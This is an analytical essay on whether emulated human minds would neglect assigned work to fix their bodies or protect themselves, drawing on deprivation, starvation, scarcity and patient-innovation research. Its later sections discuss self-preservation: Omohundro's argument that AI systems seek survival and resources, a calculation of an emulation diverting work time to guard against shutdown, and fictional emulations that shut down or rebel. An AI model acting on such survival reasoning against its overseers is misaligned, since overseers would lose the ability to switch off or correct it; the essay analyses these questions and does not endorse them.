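By 1991, according to Barabasz and colleagues, psychologists widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial. Flotation centres now sell an hour in a dark tank of warm salt water as a way to relax. A brief spell without much sensation therefore need not be distressing, but these sessions are little evidence of how people would cope with a working life in that state, because customers choose to be there and leave within the hour. According to Zubek, the longest anyone could bear the stricter water tanks of the early experiments was about eight hours.

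The makers of an emulation should therefore be careful about its first few minutes. An emulation that wakes to anxious engineers and a prominent emergency switch would be in much the same position as Orne and Scheibe's volunteers. It might also remember that its donor had read an article like Dourado's, which said it would go mad.

### Which part does the harm?

A person shut in a dark cubicle has nothing to see or hear, no company, very little room and not much to do except lie down. An emulation with working eyes and ears but a poor body would suffer only some of these hardships, so it matters which of them affect thinking.

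Zubek and two colleagues separated some of them in a 1969 study. They confined one group of volunteers for a week in a small chamber with pictures on the walls, books, a radio, a television and visitors. Another group got the same chamber without the visitors and broadcasts, but with background music and hundreds of slides. Zubek's team compared both groups with people who had spent a week seeing only formless light and hearing only steady noise. They concluded that the lack of anything meaningful to see or hear caused almost all of the impairment in thinking, and that confinement and solitude had a negligible effect. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, likewise judged social isolation relatively unimportant, though that judgement rests on experiments lasting days or weeks.

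Confinement alone could still make people restless and worried, change their self-image, make them feel that they were thinking inefficiently, and cause some experiences like hallucinations. These effects were more frequent when the volunteers also lost sight and sound. An emulation shut in a small virtual office might likewise score normally on a reasoning test but complain that it couldn't think. However, the chamber had only about four square metres of floor, and a virtual office could be much larger.

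Formless light and noise also did more harm than darkness and silence. A week of light and noise lowered people's scores in arithmetic, abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and several other tests. On the same tests, people who had spent a week in the dark did worse only at remembering and recognising nonsense syllables. Doane found the same pattern in hallucinations. Two volunteers who spent most of their stay in total darkness began to hallucinate almost as soon as Doane let in diffuse light. Doane also had four people wear the goggles while walking about, talking and listening to the radio. Two of them still hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors.

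These results suggest that feeding a meaningless glow into an emulation's optic nerve could be worse than leaving the emulation in the dark until its eyes work properly. This concern wouldn't apply to a low-resolution picture, because it has shapes in it.

Movement seems to help a great deal. In another of the Manitoba experiments, volunteers who did physical exercises during a week of formless light and noise showed almost none of the usual impairments in thinking or coordination, though they were no more likely to stay to the end. To get the same benefit, an emulation would need a body it could move and feel moving.

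Work may help too. Soviet researchers isolated people for up to 60 days and found that exercise combined with a schedule of work greatly reduced the disturbances, although Zubek had no details of their methods. This fits with how badly people in these experiments wanted stimulation. Myers and colleagues wrote that the McGill volunteers welcomed it "even in inane forms". Someone that bored might welcome a task such as reviewing a contract.

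But the kind of work would matter. In one experiment that Zubek described, people told a story about a picture before and after a day in darkness and silence, and their second stories were at least a third shorter. Peter Suedfeld, who led that experiment, thought that deprivation harmed performance most on open-ended tasks, and little or not at all on well-practised tasks with a definite answer. Hanson suggested that an emulation with crude senses could work as a novelist. If its senses were very poor, a more routine task, such as checking invoices, might suit it better.

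### What the volunteers still had

The people in these experiments still had their bodies. The volunteers could feel their breathing and the mattress under them, and the soldiers got up to eat and use the toilet. An emulation with no body simulation at all would lose much more.

People who lose a limb give some idea of what being cut off from sensation or movement might be like. Doane cites a compilation of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of cases involved a phantom limb, meaning the person still felt the missing part. Phantom limbs can seem to move or to be stuck in one position, and some people feel a ring on a finger that is gone. Similar sensations can follow a spinal cord injury. Estimates of how often phantom limbs hurt varied widely, up to 75% of cases.

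An emulation that received no signals from a body would therefore probably still feel that it had one. That body might feel the wrong size, be impossible to straighten, or hurt. Severe pain could stop the emulation from working. Some phantom pain comes from damaged nerves in the stump, which an emulation wouldn't have. But several researchers Doane reviewed thought that phantom sensations arise partly because the brain no longer gets its normal signals from the limb. If they were right, the remedy would be to supply plausible signals from every part of the body, including parts the emulation doesn't need for its work.

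Age is another reason for caution. The volunteers at McGill and in the Army were mostly in their late teens or twenties, whereas the first donors may well be old or dying, because the scan would destroy their brains. Doctors have known since the nineteenth century that patients can become delirious when both eyes are bandaged after a cataract operation. An 1863 report describes at least seven patients who became delirious between the second and fourth nights. All were over sixty, and all recovered. They had also just had surgery, so the bandages may not have been the only cause.

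### Paralysis and motivation

Dirk claimed that an army of quadriplegics would be very hard to motivate. Quadriplegia, or tetraplegia, is paralysis of all four limbs. It most often results from a spinal cord injury in the neck and usually also takes away much of the feeling below the injury.

People with tetraplegia are much less likely to have a job, and practical obstacles explain most of the gap better than low motivation does. Washing and dressing can take hours of someone else's help. Many workplaces are hard to reach, suitable equipment is expensive, and in some countries people who earn a wage can lose the benefits that pay for their care. People with more education are more likely to go back to work, partly because they can more easily get jobs that don't need strong arms or legs. An emulation wouldn't need to commute or have a carer, and its employer would already own the equipment.

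The three people with quadriplegia who use Neuralink's implant keep busy, but they are unusual in having agreed to brain surgery to use a computer. Stephen Hawking, a better-known exception, continued to work as a physicist for decades after losing almost all movement and then speech. These cases show that people can do demanding work with very little control of their bodies, but not that most people would.

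Hawking kept his sense of touch. Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck after an illness at 19, though the nerves that drive the muscles still worked. He learned to sit, stand and walk again by watching each limb and thinking about every movement, and later held an office job. An emulation with good virtual eyes and a numb virtual body would be in a similar situation. It could probably learn to type, but moving might take up a lot of its attention.

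The most extreme human case is locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but can move little except their eyes or eyelids. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking one eye to choose each letter. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Most of those whose answers they analysed said they were happy, and those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to say so.

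That result probably makes the condition look better than it is. Many members didn't take part, and people in despair may be less likely to answer a questionnaire or to join an association at all. Those who answered usually needed a helper to pass on their replies, which might have made it harder to admit to being miserable. The apparent improvement over time could also be due to the unhappiest people dying sooner. Even so, the survey makes it hard to defend dirk's assumption that a mind with almost no use of its body must be wretched.

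### An emulation that can see, hear and speak

Suppose the first emulation can see, hear and talk to people, but its body is numb and clumsy. Its situation would resemble that of Zubek's volunteers who had books and television, combined with tetraplegia. Neither condition usually stops a person from reasoning. Such an emulation could probably do structured desk work from early on, and its most likely complaints would be restlessness and a sense that its body was wrong.

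Some of the discomfort would be easy to relieve, for example by giving an emulation a clock. People who left the Army's cubicles early had often lost track of time. After four hours, they thought on average that nearly twice as long had passed, and it bothered them not to know how much longer they had to go. In an Australian experiment that Zubek cites, telling people how much time had passed helped them last in a water tank.

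The deprivation volunteers knew that they would be out within days, but an emulation's deprivation might never end, so a clock wouldn't help it count down. People with permanent paralysis can't expect an end either, and many of them adapt over months or years, but they have friends and family around them and a working heart, gut and hormones. An emulation with badly simulated body chemistry would differ from everyone in these studies. If an emulation with working eyes and ears couldn't think, faulty chemistry would be a much more likely cause than missing legs.

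Severe deprivation would probably delay an emulation's own project, such as simulating a body, as well as its assigned work. Many of the soldiers had planned to pass the time with physical activity, but few did. Myers and colleagues reported that the men had great difficulty putting any plan into action and spent almost all of their time on the bed.

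## Do people with an unmet bodily need turn their efforts to it?

An emulation with a clear head and working senses could still neglect its assigned work because it put its own body first. The lack of a proper body could keep intruding on its thoughts, as hunger does, or it could calmly decide that a better body was worth more to it than anything a client wanted. An emulation that made this decision calmly could do years of excellent work that no client had requested, but a constantly distracted one probably wouldn't.

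An unmet bodily need can take over a person's thoughts, but a need that severe rarely leads to useful work on it. Some people with a chronic illness try to invent a remedy for it, but most do not.

### Six months of hunger

In 1945, 36 American conscientious objectors went hungry for about six months so that researchers could learn how to help starving civilians recover after the war. *Experimental Starvation in Man* (Keys, Brozek and colleagues, 1945) covers the experiment up to the end of the hungry period. The men first ate normally for three months, averaging 3,150 calories a day, then lived mainly on bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage, averaging 1,755. The researchers removed two men, one for a urinary disorder and the other for psychological reasons. The remaining 34 lost an average of 24% of their body weight.

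The men became preoccupied with food. *Verifying Feighner's Hypothesis; Anorexia Nervosa Is Not a Psychiatric Disorder* quotes a participant who had not expected "the total occupation with the idea of food". Some of the men collected cookbooks or spent hours over a small meal. They also largely lost interest in sex, so hunger seems to have suppressed another bodily need that dirk took for granted.

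Each man had about 15 hours a week of household or laboratory duties and about 25 of study, besides the tests and long walks that the experiment required. The men kept this up for most of the six months, and Keys and colleagues found their morale surprisingly high at first. Over the last two months, they grew weak, apathetic and depressed. They skipped their duties or did them carelessly, largely stopped studying, and almost stopped socialising. Some also became impulsive. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* mentions spending sprees and violent urges, and adds that the symptoms disappeared once the men ate properly again.

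The preoccupation with food probably built up gradually, but the men kept to the timetable through months of real hunger. They stopped largely because their bodies were running out of energy. An emulation runs on electricity, so it could feel hungry without its brain or muscles running short of energy, unless its makers simulated that shortage too. The earlier months are therefore a better guide to how a hungry emulation would work.

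These men were unusually willing, though. They believed in the experiment's purpose and knew when it would end. According to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), interviewers found 18 of them still alive in 2003 and 2004, and all 18 said they would take part again. An emulation that had never agreed to its condition might be less patient.

The experiment is a poor test of whether hungry people would work on solving their hunger. The men already knew that eating more would solve it, but they had promised not to, and they couldn't leave the building without a companion. For most of them, the closest thing to a project of their own was collecting recipes, which didn't get them any more food.

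### Does every shortage take over the mind?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that people short of almost anything, including money or time, behave a little like the hungry men. They think a shortage draws attention towards managing whatever is scarce and away from everything else, an effect known as tunnelling. If they are right, an emulation short of bodily sensations might neglect its clients without deciding to.

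Much of their evidence comes from experiments with simple games, which they published with Anuj Shah in 2012. In one game, players fired blueberries at targets. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and "poor" players had 30, or three per level. The poor took longer to aim. When nobody could borrow, they scored 2.31 points per shot, compared with 1.67 for the rich. When players could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest, the poor borrowed the equivalent of 24% of their budget and the rich 2%, and borrowing lowered the poor players' scores. The researchers concluded that shortage had made the poor careful with each shot but inattentive to how many later shots they lost by borrowing.

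Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, in *An exercise in self-replication*, repeated all five of the 2012 experiments with much larger samples. Of their 13 original analyses, nine held up, two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two failed. The failures are the most relevant to an emulation. In the original work, players with few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of mental control, as if the shortage had tired them. In the repeat, they did slightly better than players with many guesses. The researchers also no longer found that the poor players who aimed for longest went on to borrow most, which had been their most direct evidence that focusing on one thing leads people to neglect another.

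Even the results that held up may have little to do with attention. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) point out that targets disappeared once hit, so the first few shots on a level scored best, and poor players had only those few. In the large repeat, rich and poor players did about equally well on their first three shots. Poor players also had far more occasion to borrow. In the original game, they ran out of shots with targets left on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When rich players did run out this way, they always borrowed, whereas poor players did so only 69% of the time.

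tho Pesch and colleagues then ran a new version in which everyone received the same ten offers of insurance against losing points later. Eight of the policies were good value and two were bad. The poor bought about as many of the good ones as the rich did (4.7 on average, compared with 4.9) and fewer of the bad ones.

Other studies of scarcity have replicated less well. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 of them online and got a statistically significant result in only four (*Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, 2021). In three of those four, participants were reminded of a shortage of money and then asked to make a decision about money.

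Games and reminders are weak substitutes for real hardship, but the evidence from people who are actually poor is mixed too. *Replicating scarcity* (Collins, 2022) describes an experiment in a New Jersey shopping mall, where people considered problems such as a $300 car repair before taking a reasoning test. Poorer shoppers did worse after thinking about a large bill than after a small one. Other researchers disputed the analysis. *Scarcity* (Collins) notes that the original team found the effect again by pooling three experiments, which raises questions about how robust it is. Another team tested low-income households before and after payday and found no difference in their cognitive function.

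So there is good evidence that starvation can preoccupy people, but little evidence that every shortage does. A shortage can also direct someone's attention by changing what a task requires. In an example from tho Pesch and colleagues, a diner on a tight budget has to check the prices on the menu because the bill matters. Similarly, if a numb emulation watched its hands as it typed, its employer might think it was obsessed with its body, but letting it dictate would remove the need to watch them.

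### Do bodily needs have to come first?

The psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the classic argument that they do. In 1943, he proposed that people generally attend to physiological needs, in which he included food and sex, before they care much about safety, then love, then the respect of others, and finally making full use of their abilities. On a strict reading, an emulation with unmet bodily needs would have little interest in doing its job well or earning anyone's respect. But Maslow allowed for exceptions and thought that a need only had to be partly satisfied before the next one emerged.

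Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested this in 2011 with answers to an international poll. Respondents had said whether they had enough money for food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, felt respected, learned things and chose how to spend their time. People tended to have their basic needs met before the others, roughly as Maslow would predict. But even among people whose basic needs were unmet, friendship, respect and the chance to use their abilities were associated with greater well-being.

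This suggests that an emulation could benefit from good colleagues and interesting work before its body felt right, but it doesn't follow that it would choose to work first. Tay and Diener measured how people felt about their lives, not what they spent their effort on, and a poll at one point in time can't show that meeting a need caused the better feelings. Everyone they studied also had a body, so the findings may not apply to emulations.

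### Sex and the reason to work

Dirk's claim that emulations with no hope of a partner wouldn't bother to work assumes that they would still want sex. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, dirk supported this assumption with the example of "the most brilliant quadriplegic of our time", evidently Stephen Hawking, who left his wife for his nurse. Hawking's life does suggest that desire can survive near-total paralysis, but he also kept working, which fits poorly with dirk's argument that frustrated desire stops people from working.

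If people worked mainly to attract partners, those with no sexual desire should have much less reason to work. Drugs that suppress the sex hormones allow a partial test. In 2004, Peter Schmidt and colleagues reported that only a small minority of healthy men became depressed when given such a drug for a short time, though these drugs commonly cause a loss of sexual interest. Men with prostate cancer take similar drugs for much longer, and many of those young enough to have jobs keep working. They often complain of tiredness, which could affect their work even if they still see a point in it.

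Eunuchs are a more extreme case. They held high office in the Chinese and Byzantine empires for centuries, and one of them, Zheng He, commanded the Ming dynasty's voyages across the Indian Ocean. Emperors chose these men partly for their ability and gave them strong reasons to serve, so they weren't typical. But they show that ambition doesn't depend on a normal sex drive.

Asexual people, who feel little or no sexual attraction to anyone, are a better comparison because most of them have normal hormones. In a British national survey that Anthony Bogaert analysed in 2004, they had less education and lower social status on average than other people. This is at most weak support for dirk, because they also had poorer health, which could explain much of the difference. The survey also didn't measure how motivated they were, and many asexual people have demanding careers.

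All this evidence concerns people who lack the desire, whereas dirk's emulation still has it and can't satisfy it. Priests and monks under a vow of celibacy are in a somewhat similar position, as are people who have been single for years without wanting to be. Many are unhappy about it, but they generally go to work. They also have reasons to work that are unrelated to finding a partner, such as paying the rent or enjoying what they do.

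Frustrated desire could still give an emulation a strong reason to want a better body. In 2004, Kim Anderson published a survey of which functions people with spinal cord injuries most wanted to recover. People with quadriplegia most often chose the use of their arms and hands, but people with paraplegia, who can already use theirs, most often chose sexual function. So dirk was probably right that sex would be high on an emulation's list. But people can want a function back without working to restore it, and very few people with paraplegia become spinal cord researchers.

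### People who build their own remedies

*Innovation by patients with rare diseases and chronic needs* (Oliveira, Zejnilovic and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 500 people who had a rare disease or cared for someone who did. Companies have little incentive to develop products for so few customers, so these people had a good reason to help themselves. More than half (53%) said they had developed a solution. After the researchers excluded answers that plainly didn't fit, 36% remained. Two medical experts judged that 8% of those interviewed had developed something new to medicine. The rest of the 36% had reinvented known solutions.

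Most of these projects were small, and nine in ten were changes in behaviour or treatment rather than products. One mother noticed that her son, who had trouble walking and balancing, would jump for the strings of a helium balloon, so she filled a room with balloons. A woman with a muscle disease designed a two-hooked tool for buttoning her trousers. An emulation might spend a few days on something similar and then go back to work.

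A far smaller share of the general population does even this much. Oliveira, Zejnilovic and colleagues (2019), in *Peer Adoption and Development of Health Innovations by Patients*, asked a representative sample of about 6,000 adults in Portugal whether they had developed anything to help themselves or someone close to them cope with a health problem. Of the sample, 49% had a chronic disease, but only 1.3% had developed a solution. Even if everyone who had developed one had a chronic disease, they would be less than 3% of the people with chronic diseases. Another 3.3% of the sample had adopted a solution that another patient or carer had developed.

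In the Portuguese survey, 54% of those who had developed a solution were unemployed, temporarily disabled or retired, compared with 35% of those who had neither developed nor adopted one. Working on one's own problem may get in the way of a job, but people without a job also have more time, and ill health could both put someone out of work and give them a problem to solve. The interviewers asked about things people had done in their free time, so the survey probably missed anyone who had made a career of working on their problem.

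Some patients go much further and build their own treatment systems. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to judge their doses day and night, and a bad mistake can kill them. By the early 2010s, many wore a sensor that measured their glucose and a pump that delivered insulin, but no product on sale used the sensor's readings to adjust the dose continuously. Patients and parents working on their own systems adopted the slogan "We are not waiting". One of these patients, Dana Lewis, was afraid of sleeping through her sensor's alarm. She and Scott Leibrand built a louder one, then wrote software that predicted her glucose level, and eventually, with other people's help, had the software control the pump. In 2015 they made the design public so that others could build it.

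Oliveira and colleagues also describe a hydraulics engineer with Marfan syndrome, which had dangerously widened the main artery from his heart. He designed a mesh support to go around the artery, assembled a medical and technical team, and raised the money to develop it. A surgeon fitted the support successfully, and by 2014 more than 40 patients had received the treatment.

### A lawyer who became a scientist

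Sonia Vallabh had a law degree and was working as a consultant when her mother died in 2010 of a rare brain disease. In 2011, a genetic test showed that Vallabh had inherited the mutation that caused it. The disease has no cure, and she was very likely to develop it, probably in middle age. It occurs when prion protein in the brain takes on the wrong shape and makes other copies of the protein do the same.

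Vallabh and her husband, Eric Minikel, who worked in transport planning, took evening classes in biology. They then left their careers for jobs in laboratories, and completed doctorates at Harvard in 2019. They now lead a research group looking for ways to prevent or treat the disease at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts.

Scientists already knew that mice without the prion protein cannot get prion disease and live fairly normal lives, which suggested that a drug that lowered levels of the protein might protect people too. Vallabh and Minikel worked with the drug company Ionis to test this idea in animals, and Ionis began a trial of such a drug in patients in 2024.

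Vallabh did what dirk thought an emulation would do. She gave up the work others were paying her to do and devoted her career to a problem with her own body. But she had no symptoms to distract her. She acted on a prediction that she would become ill, and she would have found it much harder to complete a doctorate if she had already been ill.

### When people take on their own problem

Besides a serious need, Lewis, Vallabh and the hydraulics engineer all had the relevant skill or could acquire it. Their problems looked solvable, because the insulin pump and the sensor already existed or because earlier research had identified the protein to attack. Nobody else seemed likely to solve their problems in time.

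The rare-disease survey gives some evidence that skill matters. People with a university degree had about twice the odds of innovating, other things being equal. The odds also rose with need, by about 30% for each step up a five-point scale of how much the disease limited someone's life, so they were nearly three times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

Most people with an illness don't meet all three conditions. Someone with an underactive thyroid can take a tablet that someone else has already invented. Someone with severe arthritis may not know how to design an artificial joint, and several companies already sell them. Someone with advanced dementia has a problem that thousands of specialists have failed to solve. These people have good reasons to leave the problem to others, even if they think about it every day.

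However, the three conditions come mostly from successful cases. People who work on their own disease for years without success rarely appear in articles about patient inventors, so nobody knows how many there are. Desperate people may well take on problems they have little hope of solving.

### An emulated engineer and an emulated lawyer

Suppose the first emulations include an engineer who wrote simulation software and a lawyer who reviewed contracts. They have identical standard bodies. Their left hands are numb, food has almost no taste, and they never feel properly rested.

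The engineer has much of the skill needed to improve the body, and it could test changes unusually quickly by adjusting the signals from the left hand and feeling the result at once. But its makers would probably be fixing the hand already, because numbness interferes with work. They might be less interested in the tiredness if the engineer's output was good, but the tiredness would be much harder to fix. It could come from errors in the brain's chemistry that no scientist yet understands, and a software engineer might not know where to begin.

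The taste of food best fits all three conditions. The engineer could plausibly write the software for it, and its employer has little reason to pay anyone else to do so. So if the engineer has a project of its own, it would probably be something that matters to the engineer but not to its employer, and that is difficult but not hopeless. The engineer would also need access to the software that runs its body, which its employer might not grant.

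The lawyer could not write the software and would know that engineers were working on at least some of the problems, which would put it in the same position as most patients. It might complain, ask for a better body as part of its terms, and review contracts in the meantime. It could also adopt whatever the engineer developed. In the Portuguese survey, adopters outnumbered developers by more than two to one, and software is easier to pass on than most medical devices.

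Vallabh's career shows that a lawyer can retrain, but she expected to die of her disease if nobody found a treatment. Bland food and constant tiredness are much weaker reasons to spend eight years learning a new profession. Retraining could be easier for an emulation running at 100 times the speed of a living brain, because the eight years would take about a month of outside time, though someone would still have to pay for the computing.

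If emulated engineers could not share their work, several might each solve the same problem. Patients often duplicate work in this way. In the rare-disease survey, 142 of the 182 solutions that passed the first screening were already known in medicine, and only 30% of the people who developed the 182 had shared their solutions with anyone. An employer with a thousand emulated engineers could lose the same weeks of work a thousand times if it didn't pass on the first engineer's solution.

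## What else would a newly emulated mind want for itself?

A new emulation might have more urgent worries than its body. Somebody else would control the computer it ran on, and could switch the emulation off, copy it or edit it. It might owe money for its own creation, have no legal right to its wages, and find that its friends talked too fast to follow. It might start a project to solve any of these problems.

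Not all of these aims would compete with assigned work. An emulation that wants to pay off a debt has a reason to work, while one that wants the law to recognise it as a person has to take time off to campaign. Ordinary people go to work largely because of things they want for themselves, but Dirk's objection assumes that anything an emulation wants for itself would compete with its job.

### Staying switched on

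An emulation would depend on other people for its continued existence. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares it to a very small child, except that it might never outgrow its dependence. Chomanski borrows the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you need a thing in order to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees, and that you are less vulnerable when there are more independent suppliers, the thing matters less to you, or rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse.

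An emulation can't reduce its dependence on computing, but it could rent it from several competing companies or sign a contract that forbids its host from shutting it down. Both would cost money, which gives the emulation a reason to earn some.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias expected almost everyone who knew about emulation to seek "some kind of cryptographic proof of non-deletion". Cryptography could supply part of this. A storage company can already prove that it still holds a file by answering unpredictable questions that it could not reliably answer without the file. But this doesn't prove that the company will keep the file tomorrow, or that it will ever run the mind again. The emulation would also struggle to check the proof, because its host could control everything it saw, so it would need a friend on the outside to check for it.

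### Backups and theft

Hanson thought backups could make those who could afford them nearly immortal. The storage need not be expensive. A human-scale simulation may need one to three petabytes of memory, and hard disks to hold a saved state of that size would cost roughly $15,000 to $60,000 at mid-2020s prices.

However, any backup can also be stolen. Hanson warned that a single theft could lead to millions of enslaved copies, and that torturing an upload would leave no direct physical evidence. He therefore expected uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security". They might prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography.

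An emulation could reduce the risks of both loss and theft, compared with keeping a single complete backup, by splitting the backup into three encrypted pieces, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. If each storage site independently has a 10% chance per year of losing what it holds and a 1% chance of being broken into, then keeping a complete backup at each of three sites gives a 0.1% chance per year of losing all three, but about a 3% chance that thieves get a copy. With one piece at each site, the chance of losing the backup is 2.8%, and the chance that thieves get enough pieces to rebuild it is 0.03%.

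A running mind is harder to protect than a stored one, because the computer normally has to decrypt it to run it. Methods of computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a brain. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that publishing emulation research openly would probably make emulations safer if people can secure the computers that run them, but might make them less safe if serious security flaws are unavoidable. A worried emulation could spend years on its own defences without finding out whether those computers can be secured.

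### Fear of death

Linssen and Lemmens argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (2016) that uploading would not free anyone from the fear of death. Backups would make death a matter of degree. An emulation restored from last night's backup would lose a day, and one restored from a ten-year-old backup would lose ten years. But somebody could still erase every backup. They also argue, following the anthropologist Ernest Becker, that an accident is more threatening to someone who would otherwise live for 900 years than to someone who would live for 90. Finally, they expect emulations to get used to any level of safety and then want more.

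They describe a study in which researchers told volunteers that a university would store a virtual likeness of them for future generations. When the volunteers learned that it wouldn't, they were so angry that the researchers abandoned the study. Some of the anger was presumably about the deception, but the volunteers were losing only a likeness.

Awareness of death seems less central to human motivation than Linssen and Lemmens claim. Most people know that they will die and still spend the day at work. When 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment on the effects of thinking about death, in a project called Many Labs 4, they found little sign of any effect.

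A little of this fear might benefit an employer. Linssen and Lemmens suggest that it sustains the wish to leave something behind, and that an emulation with a guaranteed existence could become passive. An emulation that proved theorems could satisfy this wish through its work, but one that checked invoices might have to satisfy it outside work, for example by writing a novel.

### Omohundro's argument

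An emulation could have reason to protect itself even if it felt no fear. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources. His usual example is a robot that wants only to win games of chess. It can't win games once someone has switched it off, so staying on serves its goal. Money would help it buy chess tutors, and more computing power would let it search more deeply for good moves. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to cure a disease or write sonnets.

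An emulation that cares only about its work could also have reason to protect itself first. Suppose it wants only to review its client's contracts, and there is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down at the start of the year. It can expect to do 80% of a year's work. If spending 5% of its time on safeguards cut the risk to 5%, it could expect to do about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), so it would work on its own safety for a while before reviewing contracts. But if the safeguards took 20% of its time, it could expect to do only 76% (0.80 × 0.95) and would get more done by skipping them.

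Omohundro (2009) expects AI systems to follow this logic closely because inconsistent preferences waste time and energy. In *AGI-08 Talk*, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. Competition tends to remove only the mistakes that rivals are currently exploiting. An AI that could redesign itself might remove the rest, but a first-generation emulation wouldn't have that ability.

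A newly emulated mind would pursue its goals about as consistently as its donor did. People want many things and pursue most of them half-heartedly. They smoke, put off making a will, and forget to back up their computers. Many turn down better-paid jobs because they like the one they have. So Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect emulations to want safety and money, but it doesn't show that they would want these more than everything else.

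Copying weakens the argument further, because the perfect employee would have little reason to protect itself if another copy could review the contracts equally well. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, accepts that losing one of many copies is less catastrophic, but expects each copy to want to survive anyway, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. But an emulation would have little reason to doubt the commitment of a copy made yesterday. It might still be terrified of being switched off, because people also fear death for reasons unrelated to their plans.

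### Debt and speed

Hanson expected people to create uploads on credit. In his main example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy would find life worth living. The copy could borrow money to buy its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. If it ran out of money, it might face what Hanson calls eviction from both.

The first emulation of a donor might also owe the cost of the scan. An Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $100 million over about five years. A human brain weighs roughly 3,000 times as much, so mapping one at the same price per gram would cost $300 billion. Interest at 5% would be $15 billion a year, which no single worker could pay, but a million copies could split it at $15,000 each. The price would probably fall a long way before anyone scanned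 a person. Even so, the first emulation might owe far more than it could earn alone, which would give it a reason to accept being copied as well as to work.

Debt would be much worse for a slow emulation. Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines emulated people, called "Copies", who run 17 times slower than a living brain. If a Copy borrowed at 5% a year, its debt would more than double in one year of its own life, because 17 years would pass outside. It would also finish one contract in the time a human lawyer took to finish 17. The poorest Copies in the novel are stuck because they can afford to run only very slowly, so nobody will employ them.

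Speed would also affect an emulation's friendships. Egan's Copies run so slowly that an afternoon with one takes up half a week of a visitor's life, so most relatives send recordings instead. An emulation running 100 times faster than a person would wait about a quarter of an hour for a ten-second answer. Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has asked whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time so that it could take part in ordinary society. An emulation's employer might want about the same speed, at least at first. Hanson pointed out that most of an early upload's co-workers would be ordinary people, so much faster hardware might not be worth the cost.

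### Family, law and copies

An emulation would remember its donor's spouse, children and home. In Hanson's example of a copied lawyer, the original keeps whatever only one person can have, such as a spouse, a job or a particular painting, and the copy starts from scratch. Hanson also wondered which copies would get Christmas cards. If the scan destroyed the donor's brain, the first emulation would have no living rival for the donor's spouse, job and possessions, but the next copy would.

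Without legal standing, an emulation might have no claim to any of this. It couldn't enforce a contract with its host, own its backup, or sue someone who stole a copy of it. Hanson thought that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated groups are more likely to rebel than integrated ones. Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends more on good institutions than on the conscience of whoever creates them. An emulation might spend a great deal of time trying to build those institutions, but it couldn't do so alone.

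Status would be another problem. In an Overcoming Bias post about whether workaholics have lives worth living, Hanson names status and time as the main limits on what emulations could enjoy, because virtual luxuries would be cheap. A commenter asked whether a workaholic who worked for status would still do so among billions of copies of themselves. Someone who had always been the best lawyer in the office would now be one of a million equally good ones. The commenter suggested that whoever made the copies might do better to choose someone who enjoyed work less but could cope with being "nothing special".

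Some copies might respond by working harder or taking up a speciality that the others lacked. Others might decide that they couldn't win and stop trying. Hanson expected copies to try hard to differ from each other, and cited as support that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins brought up apart. That claim looks doubtful, since a large study of twins in Minnesota found the two groups about equally alike in personality.

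### Two fictional emulations

The Copies in *Permutation City* have good bodies, but some want to die anyway. The novel opens as a Copy of Paul Durham, a healthy man, wakes up. Its toast tastes exactly like toast, and it can't find a flaw in how the shower feels. But it runs at a seventeenth of normal speed, has no legal rights, and can't call Elizabeth, whom its original is still free to see. Durham's four earlier Copies all shut themselves down within 15 minutes of waking. He reran them hundreds of times in different surroundings, but none of the changes made them want to stay. He secretly disabled the fifth Copy's means of shutting itself down.

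In the novel, 98% of Copies are of people who were very old or terminally ill, and 15% of these choose to shut down. Every Copy of a young and healthy person has chosen to shut down. If the remaining 2% were all young and healthy, about one in six of all Copies would shut down.

Egan invented these numbers, so they are not evidence, and they depend on a healthy donor surviving the scan. The Copy can then compare its life with the original's and tell itself that shutting down is like waking from a dream. The first real emulations would probably have no surviving original, so they would be more like the Copies of the old and dying, most of whom stay. The simulated body also makes staying more appealing. The fifth Copy begins to want to go on living when it stretches in the virtual sunshine.

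The short story "Lena", by qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, a brain scan from 2031 and the first that anyone could run. Its users start it repeatedly from the same saved state, and have learned that it works best if they say the year is 2033, because it then believes it is a pioneer in an exciting new field. If they give a much later date, it asks awkward questions or becomes alarmed. It does menial work well for a few hundred hours, then does worse and eventually rebels.

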